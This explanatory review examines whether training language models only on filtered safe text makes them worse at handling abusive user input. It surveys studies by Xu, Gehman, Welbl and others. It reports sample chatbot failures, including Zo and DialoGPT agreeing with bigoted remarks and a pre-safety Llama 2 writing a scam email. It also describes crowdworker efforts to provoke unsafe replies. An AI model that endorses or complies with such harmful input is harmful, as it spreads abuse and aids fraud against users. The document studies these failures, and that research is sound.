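# Safe-only training data versus broad pretraining and fine-tuning: how language models handle harmful text from users

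## What does the warning about under-exposed models say, and where does it come from?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web and some of it abusive, hateful or dangerous. To stop a model from writing such text, a developer can remove the harmful material before training, or train on the broad collection and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly warned that a model trained on almost no harmful text will respond badly when a user supplies some, and may repeat it.

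### Training a model and sorting its text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the usual formulation of what a language model learns. A text is a sequence of words x₁, …, xₙ, and the model estimates its probability one word at a time:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the words that come next in the training text. To write, the model draws a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. A user's message becomes part of the same text, so if the message is an insult, the model has to predict what follows an insult, using whatever it learned about that from its training data.

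Developers train language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining on a very large corpus, which produces a base model that continues text in ways that resemble the corpus. Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples that shapes how the model replies. It is part of post-training, which covers all changes developers make to a model's weights after pretraining, including training on people's preferences between replies. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes an early case, Facebook's BlenderBot, which was pretrained on Reddit discussions and then fine-tuned on small sets of conversations chosen to display personality, knowledge and empathy. The fine-tuning improved the model's conversation and could also reduce the toxicity (rude, hateful or abusive language) it had learned in pretraining.

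A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers sort it with a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. They can also run the classifier on users' messages or the model's replies. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained theirs partly on about 150,000 online comments from a dataset about personal attacks. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's moderation tool gives a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or graphic violence. OpenAI does not disclose the score needed to trigger a flag.

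Classifiers can give the same text different labels, so "safe" text is always text that a particular classifier passed at a particular threshold. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an advertisement for cannabis gummies. Pretraining filters let it through, two safety classifiers labeled it unsafe, and another labeled it controversial.

Safe-only pretraining uses a classifier to filter the whole corpus, then trains the model from the start on what remains. The standard pipeline pretrains on broad text, lightly filtered at most, and then fine-tunes on curated examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their pretraining filters vaguely or not at all, while most research on harm had moved to post-training. Some developers use both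 filtering and post-training. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for sexual content and personal data, followed by safety-focused post-training.

### The history of the warning

A forerunner of the idea appeared in 2018, when Cercas Curry and Rieser, in *#MeToo*, sent 35 sexually harassing prompts to a range of chatbots and asked whether bad training data explained the bad replies. They trained a small chatbot on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages, filtered to remove profanity. It still gave answers that read as flirtation, such as "How about you ask me?" when asked about its body. A follow-up with 109 prompts, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019), classed 44% of this chatbot's replies as flirtatious, and crowdworkers rated it level with two bots built for adult conversation.

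They explained that an innocent sentence becomes flirtatious when it follows a sexual remark, so clean training data cannot guarantee a clean reply. They did not argue that the chatbot failed because its training data lacked abuse. With 20,000 examples, that data contained little of anything, and the chatbots that learned from data were mostly incoherent whatever the prompt.

The warning in its present form comes from Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, who compared ways of making chatbots safer. One was to delete every training example that a safety classifier flagged. They wanted to filter the pretraining data as well, because a model trained on offensive language there would retain it and could use it. But they warned that filtering could leave models "susceptible when confronting such language because they will have never seen it before". They also noted that their models often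 copied the user's input and so might copy offensive input.

That wording is cautious, with a "can" and a "might", but the same paper makes the claim more strongly elsewhere. It says that a model trained exclusively on non-toxic text "would not know how to answer" hostile messages, and that chatbots' habit of agreeing with people would produce bad results in such exchanges. It also says that a model must have been exposed to aggressive input to be able to respond to it.

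Xu and colleagues trained chatbots on filtered pretraining data themselves, but they supported the general claim with other researchers' evidence, mainly from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web documents with low toxicity scores. When they generated 25 outputs per prompt, the probability that at least one was toxic fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for toxic prompts. With no prompt, it fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Xu and colleagues fairly summarised this as showing that models trained on cleaner data produce less toxic text unprompted but remain vulnerable to bad prompts.

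It is poor evidence about under-exposed models, though, because GPT-2 was not under-exposed. By the same toxicity measure, 4.3% of the documents in its original pretraining corpus were toxic, and Gehman and colleagues suggested that the model might have memorised some of that material. Its problem may therefore have been a failure to forget harmful text rather than a lack of exposure to it.

Another result in *RealToxicityPrompts* seems more relevant to the warning, but the paper misdescribes the model's training data. It reports that CTRL-WIKI produced toxic text for toxic prompts with a probability of 0.82, barely below the other models, "even though it was trained on just Wikipedia". CTRL-WIKI is actually the CTRL model with a Wikipedia code placed before the prompt. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 140 GB of text, each piece beginning with a code for its source, and that text included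 posts from 45 Reddit communities and OpenWebText, a large scrape of web pages. The result therefore doesn't show that a model trained only on Wikipedia produces toxic text when given toxic prompts.

Later papers nevertheless repeated the claim. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), a survey of chatbot safety, cites Gehman and colleagues and the 2018 harassment study for it. The circle of researchers was small, and Rieser and two of the people behind *Recipes for Safety* helped write the survey. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) states as fact that under-exposed models "struggle to respond to offensive user content", again citing Gehman and colleagues. The paper is more guarded when it justifies its own design, saying without a reference that "it is argued" that such a model fails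 and may "just quote the harmful content back".

Meta acted on a related belief. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company chose not to remove toxic text from its pretraining data, partly so that the model could be used to detect hate speech, and partly because a broadly trained model would need fewer examples in safety tuning. The second reason concerns how easily a model learns good behaviour, and it could be true even if filtered models handled abuse well. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out text related to biological threats, relays a more recent speculation similar to the 2020 warning, that language models sometimes need to "understand" harmful behaviour in order to resist exhibiting it.

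### How Lu and colleagues used it

Lu and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a platform where people talk to chatbots for entertainment, studied whether safer chatbots drive users away. Their paper is relevant here because it compares the two routes, gives a formal rule for the safe data, and chooses a route because of the warning.

Let D be a general dataset, G(y) a measure of how threatening a text y is, and ε an agreed threshold. The safe dataset D⁽ˢ⁾ takes in the texts that score below the threshold:

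G(y) < ε ⟹ y ∈ D⁽ˢ⁾, for y in D

They observe that the simplest way to get a chatbot that writes only safe text is to train it only on the safe data, D⁽ˢ⁾. But they cite the argument that such a model fails on harmful input, so they pretrain on D and fine-tune on D⁽ˢ⁾ instead. They use OpenAI's moderation tool in place of G and drop any example it flags for hate, sexual content or violence.

To avoid evaluating the chatbots with the same classifier that had selected their training data, they used a different one. A chatbot's safety score is one minus the average threat score of 10,000 of its replies. They also recorded how many new users came back after 30 days, relative to the baseline.

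| Chatbot | How Lu and colleagues made it | Safety score | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-ai-base-u | GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and literature | 50.5% | baseline |
| chat-ai-base-s | The baseline, fine-tuned further on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| chat-ai-safe | chat-ai-base-s, fine-tuned on users' suggested edits to replies, with flagged edits removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
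| chat-ai-unsafe | chat-ai-base-s, fine-tuned on all the suggested edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| chat-ai-unsafe-mod | chat-ai-unsafe with a moderation layer that rejects responses detected as unsafe | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Chat-ai-safe and chat-ai-unsafe both start from the same model, which scores 60.0%. Fine-tuning on filtered edits raises the score by about ten points, while fine-tuning on unfiltered edits lowers it by about fourteen.

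None of this tests the warning. All five chatbots descend from GPT-J, which was trained on The Pile, a large public corpus, and nobody in the study trained a model from scratch on safe text. The baseline's fine-tuning data wasn't all safe either. Its model card, preserved in ComradeGrigory's *Update README.md* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 2 GB of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. A test would send the same harmful messages to two models that differ only in that one was trained on D and the other on D⁽ˢ⁾. Lu and colleagues had no such pair, and their score averages over users' conversations in general, so it cannot isolate the replies to harmful messages. They assumed the warning was right and built accordingly, which was reasonable for a company with a product to run but is not evidence for the warning.

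### Five failures under one heading

The warning is hard to test partly because it covers several kinds of bad reply. Dinan and colleagues began to separate them by distinguishing the case where a chatbot produces abuse unprompted. They named this case after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 for offensive posts. Filtering should help there, and the warning's proponents agree that it does. The dispute is over what happens when the harmful text comes from the user, where at least five things can go wrong.

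Lu and colleagues mention that an under-exposed model may repeat a user's harmful text, and the 2018 harassment study had already found chatbots returning users' insults. Broadly trained models do it too. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public exchanges with the chatbot Grok, found that it occasionally adopted a hostile user's slang and profanity. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found models including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 highly vulnerable when a user puts harmful material in a harmless task such as translation. To attribute an under-exposed model's repetition of abuse to under-exposure, one would therefore have to show that it repeats abuse more than a comparable model with broad training.

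An under-exposed model may agree with harmful text from a user. Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect and give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo. When told that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo answered "Heck women:(". Such a reply need not contain any offensive words, since even "I agree with you!" is harmful in response to an offensive message.

A model may comply with a harmful request. *Llama 2* includes an example in which a model is asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. Before the later stage of safety training, the model wrote the email, including a story about a robbery abroad. Afterwards it refused. Complying takes some competence at the harmful task, so an under-exposed model might do better here because it has learned less about such tasks.

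A model can also fail to recognise harm at all. Dinan and colleagues cite an exchange in which a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that night, and Siri set an alarm. Siri missed the danger, though it didn't copy or endorse anything harmful. Exposure to harmful text seems most clearly relevant to this kind of failure, because a model presumably learns to tell abuse from ordinary speech by seeing examples of both.

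Finally, the reply may be safe but useless. Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot which answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" never offends anyone. BlenderBot sometimes came close to this. *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (2021) reports that BlenderBot's clean fine-tuning data led it to wander off topic and ask questions like "do you have a pet", which made unsafe replies harder to provoke.

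Which of these problems a study can find depends on how it measures safety. A toxicity classifier applied only to the reply, like the one behind Lu and colleagues' safety score, will catch a repeated slur, but it will miss the cheerful agreement and give the question about pets a top safety score.

### Two meanings of "curated"

The standard pipeline ends with fine-tuning on "curated" examples, a term used for two quite different kinds of data. Lu and colleagues use it to mean data with everything harmful taken out. The developers of *Llama 2* use it for data that includes harmful requests, which they collected by asking annotators to write prompts likely to draw unsafe behaviour, across topics such as terrorism, self-harm and bad medical advice, and then to write the safe and helpful reply the model should have given. After a few thousand such demonstrations, the model was already writing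 safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

Xu and colleagues use one training example to show the difference between plain filtering and their proposed alternative, which they called baking in safety. Someone remarks, with an obscenity, on how ugly a man is, and the original reply is "So are you!" Plain filtering removes the example. Baking in safety keeps the remark but replaces the reply with an offer to talk about something else, in this case paddleboarding. They introduced the warning as the reason for baking in safety. If a filtered model was trained on no abuse, the remedy is to train it on abuse paired with decent replies.

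Lu and colleagues accepted the diagnosis but chose a different remedy. Their pipeline includes harmful text in pretraining, with no guidance about how to answer it, and removes harmful examples from the fine-tuning data. A model trained this way has certainly been exposed to abuse, but in a corpus of ordinary human writing, people quite often answer abuse with replies like "So are you!"

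## Why might a model repeat or accept harmful text it has never seen?

A model trained only on safe text has not learned bad replies to abuse from people, so any it gives must have another source. It may copy the user's words, agree out of a habit learned from polite conversation, or improvise because nothing in its training resembled the message.

### How the context shapes the next word

The units that a language model predicts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

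p(next token = w | context) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. A token can therefore get a high score either because it was common in similar training text or because an attention head copied it from the context.

Filtering training data mainly makes a model less likely to produce harmful words when the context is harmless, because those words have to come from what it learned in training. When the user has just typed a harmful word, the model can copy it from the message, even if it has never seen the word before. The models in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, and a model like that can combine pieces to spell out a slur that its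 training data never contained.

A hostile message also makes hostile continuations more likely in general. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts, and links this to models repeating phrases from the prompt. The prompts were the first halves of sentences written by people. Gehman and colleagues, who collected the sentences, found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity of the first halves and that of the original second halves, although their sampling method may have lowered that figure.

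### Copying from the context

Xu and colleagues based their remark about copying on earlier work on repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that their transformer's most likely next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people wrote next. When the model always chose its most likely token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The researchers blamed the training objective and noted that more data had not fixed the problem.

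Chatbots also tended to repeat the other speaker's words. *Don't Say That!* (2019) describes dialogue models as copying too much from the conversation so far, and proposes a training penalty to reduce this. Xu and colleagues' main chatbot had a cruder safeguard, a rule against repeating any sequence of three tokens from the conversation. The rule stopped it from repeating a whole abusive sentence word for word, but it could still repeat a one-word insult.

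Research on transformers' internal workings has since explained how a model can copy text it has never seen in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a user writes "Velts are vermin", about an invented people, and the model's reply begins with "Velts", these heads can make "are vermin" more likely to follow.

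1. While processing the user's message, an attention head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The word "are" now carries the information that it followed "Velts".
2. At the new "Velts", a head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a token that followed "Velts" earlier. It finds "are" and raises that token's score.
3. Once the model has written "are", the same step raises the score of "vermin".

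The rule works for any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Safe-only pretraining should not prevent these heads from forming, because names and phrases recur in every kind of document. Removing them from small models greatly weakened the models' use of context. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism in those models as more complex but built on the same principle. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters.

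A word can also become more likely just because it appeared earlier in the prompt, even without a repeated sequence. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes, and the word became a more probable answer in all five models they tried. Words that started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 often became 10 to 100 times more likely.

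Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found across 26 models that putting a whole sentence in the prompt made the model more likely to repeat it. Larger models generally copied less. In the Qwen3 family, putting an opinion in the prompt made each of its tokens about 50 times more likely on average in the smallest model and about 29 times more likely in the largest. But the larger models were also more likely to produce other statements on similar topics. A larger model may therefore be less likely to repeat an insult exactly but more likely to write something similar.

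### Agreeing with the speaker

A model can accept a harmful statement without repeating any of it. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads for offensiveness and agreement. People agreed with the comment in 42% of replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of replies to safe ones. *Just Say No* suggests that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so the replies come from sympathisers.

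DialoGPT and GPT-3 both agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones, even though DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. Only about 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% for GPT-3, a much larger model with broader training. Filtering by phrase apparently reduced DialoGPT's profanity but not its tendency to agree with offensive comments.

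Training on safe replies can make a model agree with offensive text more often. Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier judged safe, then tested it on 500 offensive threads. Offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreeing replies rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they used only replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0%. The classifier that detected agreement made many mistakes, so the agreement figures are rough. Human judges found a similar pattern in BlenderBot, which gave the fewest offensive replies of four chatbots but agreed most often.

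A model probably accepts harmful text it has never seen because agreement is usually a good reply in friendly conversation. BlenderBot had learned to open replies with phrases such as "I know right?", which are harmless after a complaint about the weather but harmful after a racist remark. Disagreement is also scarce in the data. In five million Reddit threads, Baheti and colleagues' classifier identified only about 10,000 disagreeing replies with high confidence.

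### Having no suitable reply to draw on

Filtering can remove good answers to abuse along with the abuse. One of Xu and colleagues' filters removed a training example if the safety classifier flagged either the message or the reply. It would therefore remove a calm rebuttal of an insult because of the insult itself.

A model trained on text with no abusive messages has no direct examples of how to respond to one. It still assigns probabilities to the next token, based on what it learned from other messages. A poor first word then becomes part of the context for the second, so mistakes can build up. This explains why the model might answer badly, but not whether it would agree with the message, copy it, or reply with something unrelated.

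### What filtering can and cannot reduce: an invented example

Suppose a model echoes harmful input with probability e = 0.15. When it doesn't echo, it produces unsafe text with probability u, the same as on safe input. Then:

P(unsafe reply | safe input) = u

P(unsafe reply | harmful input) = e + (1 − e)u

Now suppose filtering cuts u from 0.10 to 0.01 and leaves e alone.

| Input | Unsafe replies before filtering | Unsafe replies after filtering | Reduction |
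|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.100 | 0.010 | 90% |
| Harmful | 0.235 | 0.159 | 33% |

Even a perfect filter (u = 0) would leave 15% of replies to harmful input unsafe. This is a mild version of the warning, since filtering still helps in every case, but much less when the user supplies the harmful text.

The stronger version is that filtering makes the model worse at handling harmful input. In this example, e, the rate at which the model echoes harmful input, would have to rise above about 22.7%, or 1.5 times its previous value, for the filtered model to give more unsafe replies than the unfiltered one. Experiments that only show a filtered model still failing on harmful input therefore support the mild version but don't test the strong one.

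### How often users supply harmful text

Xu and colleagues cite several studies of how people treat chatbots. Hill and colleagues (2015) found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. Lortie and Guitton (2011) found that people were more aggressive when they believed their partner was a bot. Older work by De Angeli and colleagues suggested that one in ten conversations may contain unprovoked abuse. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a labelled sample of conversations with three chat systems, 20% of the labels marked abuse, and 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself.

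Recent figures are mostly lower, and they depend heavily on the definition and the classifier. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT conversations, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages, and a second classifier flagged 4.1%. People may avoid sharing conversations in which they were abusive, so the true rates could be higher.

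*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), the newest measurement, counts insults and threats, attempts to trick the model, and requests for harmful content. Its upper estimate is 4.96% of turns, or 0.90% after correcting for false alarms. Attempts to trick the model cluster in the opening message, while insults build up as a conversation goes on.

Yan and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million by mid-2025. If each sent one message a week, even the lowest of these rates, 0.90%, would amount to over six million messages a week. Harmful inputs would also cause a larger share of unsafe replies as filtering improved. If 3% of the inputs in the invented example were harmful, they would cause about 7% of unsafe replies before filtering and about a third afterwards.

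### The case against the warning

No real filter produces a model that has never seen harmful text. C4, a large web corpus, excludes pages containing any word on a list that includes slurs, yet Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of its documents, roughly two million, still scored as toxic. Filters are especially likely to miss abuse that contains no swear words.

Safe text also contains a lot of information about harm. News reports describe harassment and its consequences, histories explain persecution, and novels show characters responding to cruelty. A capable model might learn from these what an insult is and how a decent person answers one, then apply that to an insult it has never seen. But filters can remove some of this material too. Welbl and colleagues found that their filters removed too much text about marginalised groups, who are frequent targets of abuse.

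Their experiment also provides evidence against the strong version of the warning, because the model trained on the most heavily filtered data was much less likely than the standard one to continue toxic text with more toxic text. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, on C4 and on versions of it filtered for toxicity, the strictest of which kept only 22% of the documents. They then generated 25 continuations per prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. The strictest filter reduced this rate from 0.16 to 0.04 with no prompt, and from 0.87 to 0.41 with toxic prompts.

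At first sight these numbers still fit the mild version, since the reduction is 75% without a prompt and only 53% with a toxic one. But "at least once in 25 tries" is a misleading measure when failures are common. A model that writes something toxic 8% of the time will do so at least once in 25 tries for about 88% of prompts, so there is little room for the score to get worse. If every try in a given condition had the same independent chance q of being toxic, the measured probability P would be

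P = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵

Solving for q gives a fairer comparison:

| Experiment | Input | Toxic per try, before | Toxic per try, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues, trained from scratch on filtered text | None | 0.7% | 0.2% | 77% |
| Welbl and colleagues, trained from scratch on filtered text | Toxic prompt | 7.8% | 2.1% | 73% |
| Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | None | 1.6% | 0.4% | 76% |
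| Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | Toxic prompt | 8.1% | 3.5% | 57% |

These estimates are rough because prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke. The gap almost disappears for the models trained from scratch but remains for GPT-2, which had already seen toxic text before its extra training. If lack of exposure were the main problem, one would expect the opposite.

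Contextual entrainment may help to explain why filtering training data also works when prompts are toxic. In Niu and colleagues' results, appearing in the prompt seems to multiply a token's existing probability, whereas the invented example gives echoing a fixed probability that filtering cannot change. If a slur has a probability of 0.0001 and appearing in the prompt makes it 100 times more likely, its probability rises to 0.01. If filtering first lowers the probability to 0.000001, the same multiplier raises it only to 0.0001. Induction heads could be harder to offset because they can strongly favour one particular token, but they need a repeated sequence.

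Models trained on harmful text copy it too. Niu and colleagues studied ordinary, broadly trained models, as did Liu and Chu. Extra training to follow instructions made Liu and Chu's models less susceptible to misleading context, but did not eliminate the effect. On all five platforms in *ShareChat*, chatbot replies were more toxic in conversations where users were more toxic, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Some of this may come from users who requested and received explicit material, so the correlation does not prove that the chatbots were mirroring abuse. But it also provides no evidence that training on harmful text prevents mirroring.

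### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms imply different results when a filtered model and an otherwise identical broadly trained model receive the same harmful messages.

| Mechanism | Expected behaviour of the filtered model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from context | Repeats harmful words about as often as the broad model, and repeats harmless made-up words just as readily | Copying of harmful words falls as much as unprompted toxicity |
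| Agreement | Endorses harmful statements at least as often, in clean language | Endorsement falls with filtering alone |
| No suitable reply | Gives erratic or irrelevant answers to abuse but normal answers to other messages | Sensible answers to abuse without any training on it |
| Generalisation from safe text | Answers abuse sensibly, and does so better as models grow | Failures persist in large, capable models |
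| Hostile replies learned from broad text | Retaliates less than the broad model | Equal retaliation from both models |

They also need different remedies. A ban on repeated phrases would reduce copying, and Liu and Chu roughly halved contextual entrainment by switching off 2% to 4% of a model's attention heads. Neither would stop a model from agreeing with a bigot in its own words. Baheti and colleagues' results support preventing that by choosing training replies for their stance as well as their politeness. If the model lacks a suitable reply, training it on a modest number of abusive messages paired with good answers should be enough.

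## What did the early chatbot and language-model experiments find?

Researchers ran the first experiments on filtered training data between 2020 and 2022. Xu and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them on a mixture of friendly and hostile conversations. A year later, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind did the same with models that continue a text, but reported the results for toxic prompts separately. Filtering made unsafe output less common in both experiments.

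### Keep, delete or replace

Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to flag Reddit training examples in which the message or the reply was unsafe. They could keep a flagged example, delete it, or "bake in" safety by keeping the message and replacing the reply with a change of subject. A model trained on these replacements learns the classifier's judgments and can then run without the classifier. Every replacement used the same template, an offer to talk about something else with a topic drawn at random from 1,087 that the researchers considered safe.

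The researchers also tried a vague apology as the standard reply, but people found it dull. When people compared conversations with those of ordinary BlenderBot, they preferred the apologetic chatbot only 40% of the time and the one that changed the subject 46% of the time. The second shortfall was not statistically significant. In friendly conversation, the chatbot designed to change the subject never did so unnecessarily.

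### Filtered chatbots on Reddit conversations

To compare these treatments, Xu and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch. They also tried deleting all posts by anyone with more than 12% of their posts flagged. Each model then replied to Reddit conversations held back from training, and a classifier scored the replies. The classifier flagged 16.5% of the original human replies.

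| Treatment of the pretraining data | Replies flagged after pretraining | Replies flagged after conversational fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 15.9% | no result |
| Delete toxic authors | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Delete flagged examples | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Replace replies | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| Replace replies, and mix some changes of subject into fine-tuning | – | 6.1% |
| Replace replies, and mix in three times as many | – | 0.2% |

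Xu and colleagues found that deleting flagged examples worked better than deleting toxic authors' posts, even though it removed 30% of the data, compared with 70%. They concluded that many people who are usually civil sometimes write toxic posts.

The drop from 15.9% to 5.8% counts against the strong version of the warning, that filtering makes a model worse at handling harmful input. The test conversations came from the same source as the pretraining data, where the classifier had flagged the message or the reply in 30% of examples, so many of the test conversations were presumably hostile. If the filtered model had responded very badly whenever a conversation was hostile, its score should have been worse.

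The score is an average, though, so it could hide worse results in hostile conversations. If a fifth of the conversations were hostile and all the filtered model's flagged replies came in those, it would have replied badly to 29% of the hostile conversations, which might be no better than the unfiltered model. That assumption is extreme, but Xu and colleagues didn't report hostile conversations separately, so their figures can't rule it out.

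These results are less useful for comparing filtering with the standard pipeline, because Xu and colleagues didn't fine-tune the unfiltered 400-million-parameter model. The closest substitute is their 2.7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it on polite conversations produced BlenderBot and reduced flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0%. The same proportional reduction would take the smaller model from 15.9% to about 8%, not far above the 6.8% for the model trained without the flagged examples. Most of filtering's advantage may therefore disappear once the filtered and unfiltered models have both been fine-tuned.

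After pretraining, the baked-in model changed the subject far too often, so Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary polite conversations. Its rate of flagged replies then rose to 13.2%, about twice that of the model trained without flagged examples. The rate fell to 0.2% only when they mixed changes of subject back into the fine-tuning data. Pretraining on abusive messages evidently wasn't enough to protect the model, and the fine-tuning data also had to include the safe replies.

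### When people tried to provoke the chatbots

Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to hold 5,784 conversations in which they tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. The workers got better at provoking unsafe replies from one conversation to the next, and also within a single conversation as they found that bot's weaknesses.

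For the final test, the researchers took 180 more of these conversations, cut them short and had each chatbot write the next reply. Three people judged whether each reply was acceptable.

| Chatbot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 52.8% |
| DialoGPT, made to write longer replies | 61.7% |
| GPT-2 | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot before conversational fine-tuning | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot | 55.0% |
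| BlenderBot with safety baked in from scratch | 68.3% |
| BlenderBot with safety baked in by fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| BlenderBot with the best separate safety classifier | 94.4% |

With only 180 conversations, a difference of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance, so the unprotected chatbots are hard to rank. But the advantage of the BlenderBot model fine-tuned for safety is too large to dismiss as chance.

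Ordinary fine-tuning on polite conversations didn't help in this test. BlenderBot scored 57.2% before it and 55.0% after, even though the same fine-tuning had roughly halved its flagged replies on Reddit. BlenderBot seems to have learned from those conversations to be pleasant, but not how to respond when someone is unpleasant. Fine-tuning the same broadly pretrained model on hostile messages paired with safe replies raised the score to 75.6%. So the content of the fine-tuning data mattered a great deal, and removing everything harmful from it was not the best choice.

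The model trained from scratch with safety built in scored only 68.3%. It changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit conversations, most of which can't have been abusive, but in only 0.4% of conversations written by crowdworkers. It may have learned to recognise Reddit instead of abuse. This could explain the low score, because the people provoking it were crowdworkers, and many of their messages would not have looked much like Reddit posts.

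The separate classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and changed the subject if it judged either unsafe. It did best by a wide margin, but Xu and colleagues had given it an advantage by training it on about 5,000 conversations collected in the same way as those in the test. A classifier without that training brought BlenderBot to 87.2%, still well above either baked-in model.

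Xu and colleagues did not run this test on the filtered 400-million-parameter models. This is a serious gap because the test is closer than the Reddit comparison to the situation the warning describes, and the models' good Reddit scores are a poor guide to how they would have done. Another 400-million-parameter model, steered towards a calm style, had 3.8% of its Reddit replies flagged, compared with 16.1% without steering, but when people tried to provoke it, 60.0% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% without steering.

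This test would also have missed some of the failures the warning predicts. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the published version of the work, that a chatbot that merely repeated its input could do well against subtle provocation, because a copy of an inoffensive message is also inoffensive. The same chatbot would fail as soon as a user typed a slur.

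### Chatbots with partly filtered data

DialoGPT was the closest thing to a filtered model in the provocation test. According to *DialoGPT* (2019), its developers left out many subreddits likely to contain offensive material and dropped any example whose reply contained a phrase on a large blocklist. They didn't apply the blocklist to the messages before the reply, so a hostile message with a clean reply could stay in the data. The training data therefore probably included a fair amount of abuse from the user's side of a conversation.

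It did no better than the unfiltered chatbots. In one test conversation, a person says that they make fun of old people, who are "gross", and DialoGPT answers, "They are gross." BlenderBot also agrees, at greater length. On Reddit conversations, the classifier flagged 21.4% of DialoGPT's replies, although only 0.1% contained a word from a list of offensive terms. This fits the earlier finding that few of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity. BlenderBot used listed words more often, in 1.7% of replies, but the classifier flagged only 10.0% of its replies.

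Baheti and colleagues' total counts of offensive replies are more favourable to DialoGPT. Crowdworkers judged 179 of its replies to 2,000 Reddit threads offensive, compared with 389 of GPT-3's. Half of the threads were chosen because the last comment looked offensive. DialoGPT's filtering may partly explain the difference, but GPT-3 was also about 500 times larger and had not been trained specifically for conversation. Crowdworkers also found about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible, twice the rate for GPT-3, and incoherent replies may be less likely to offend.

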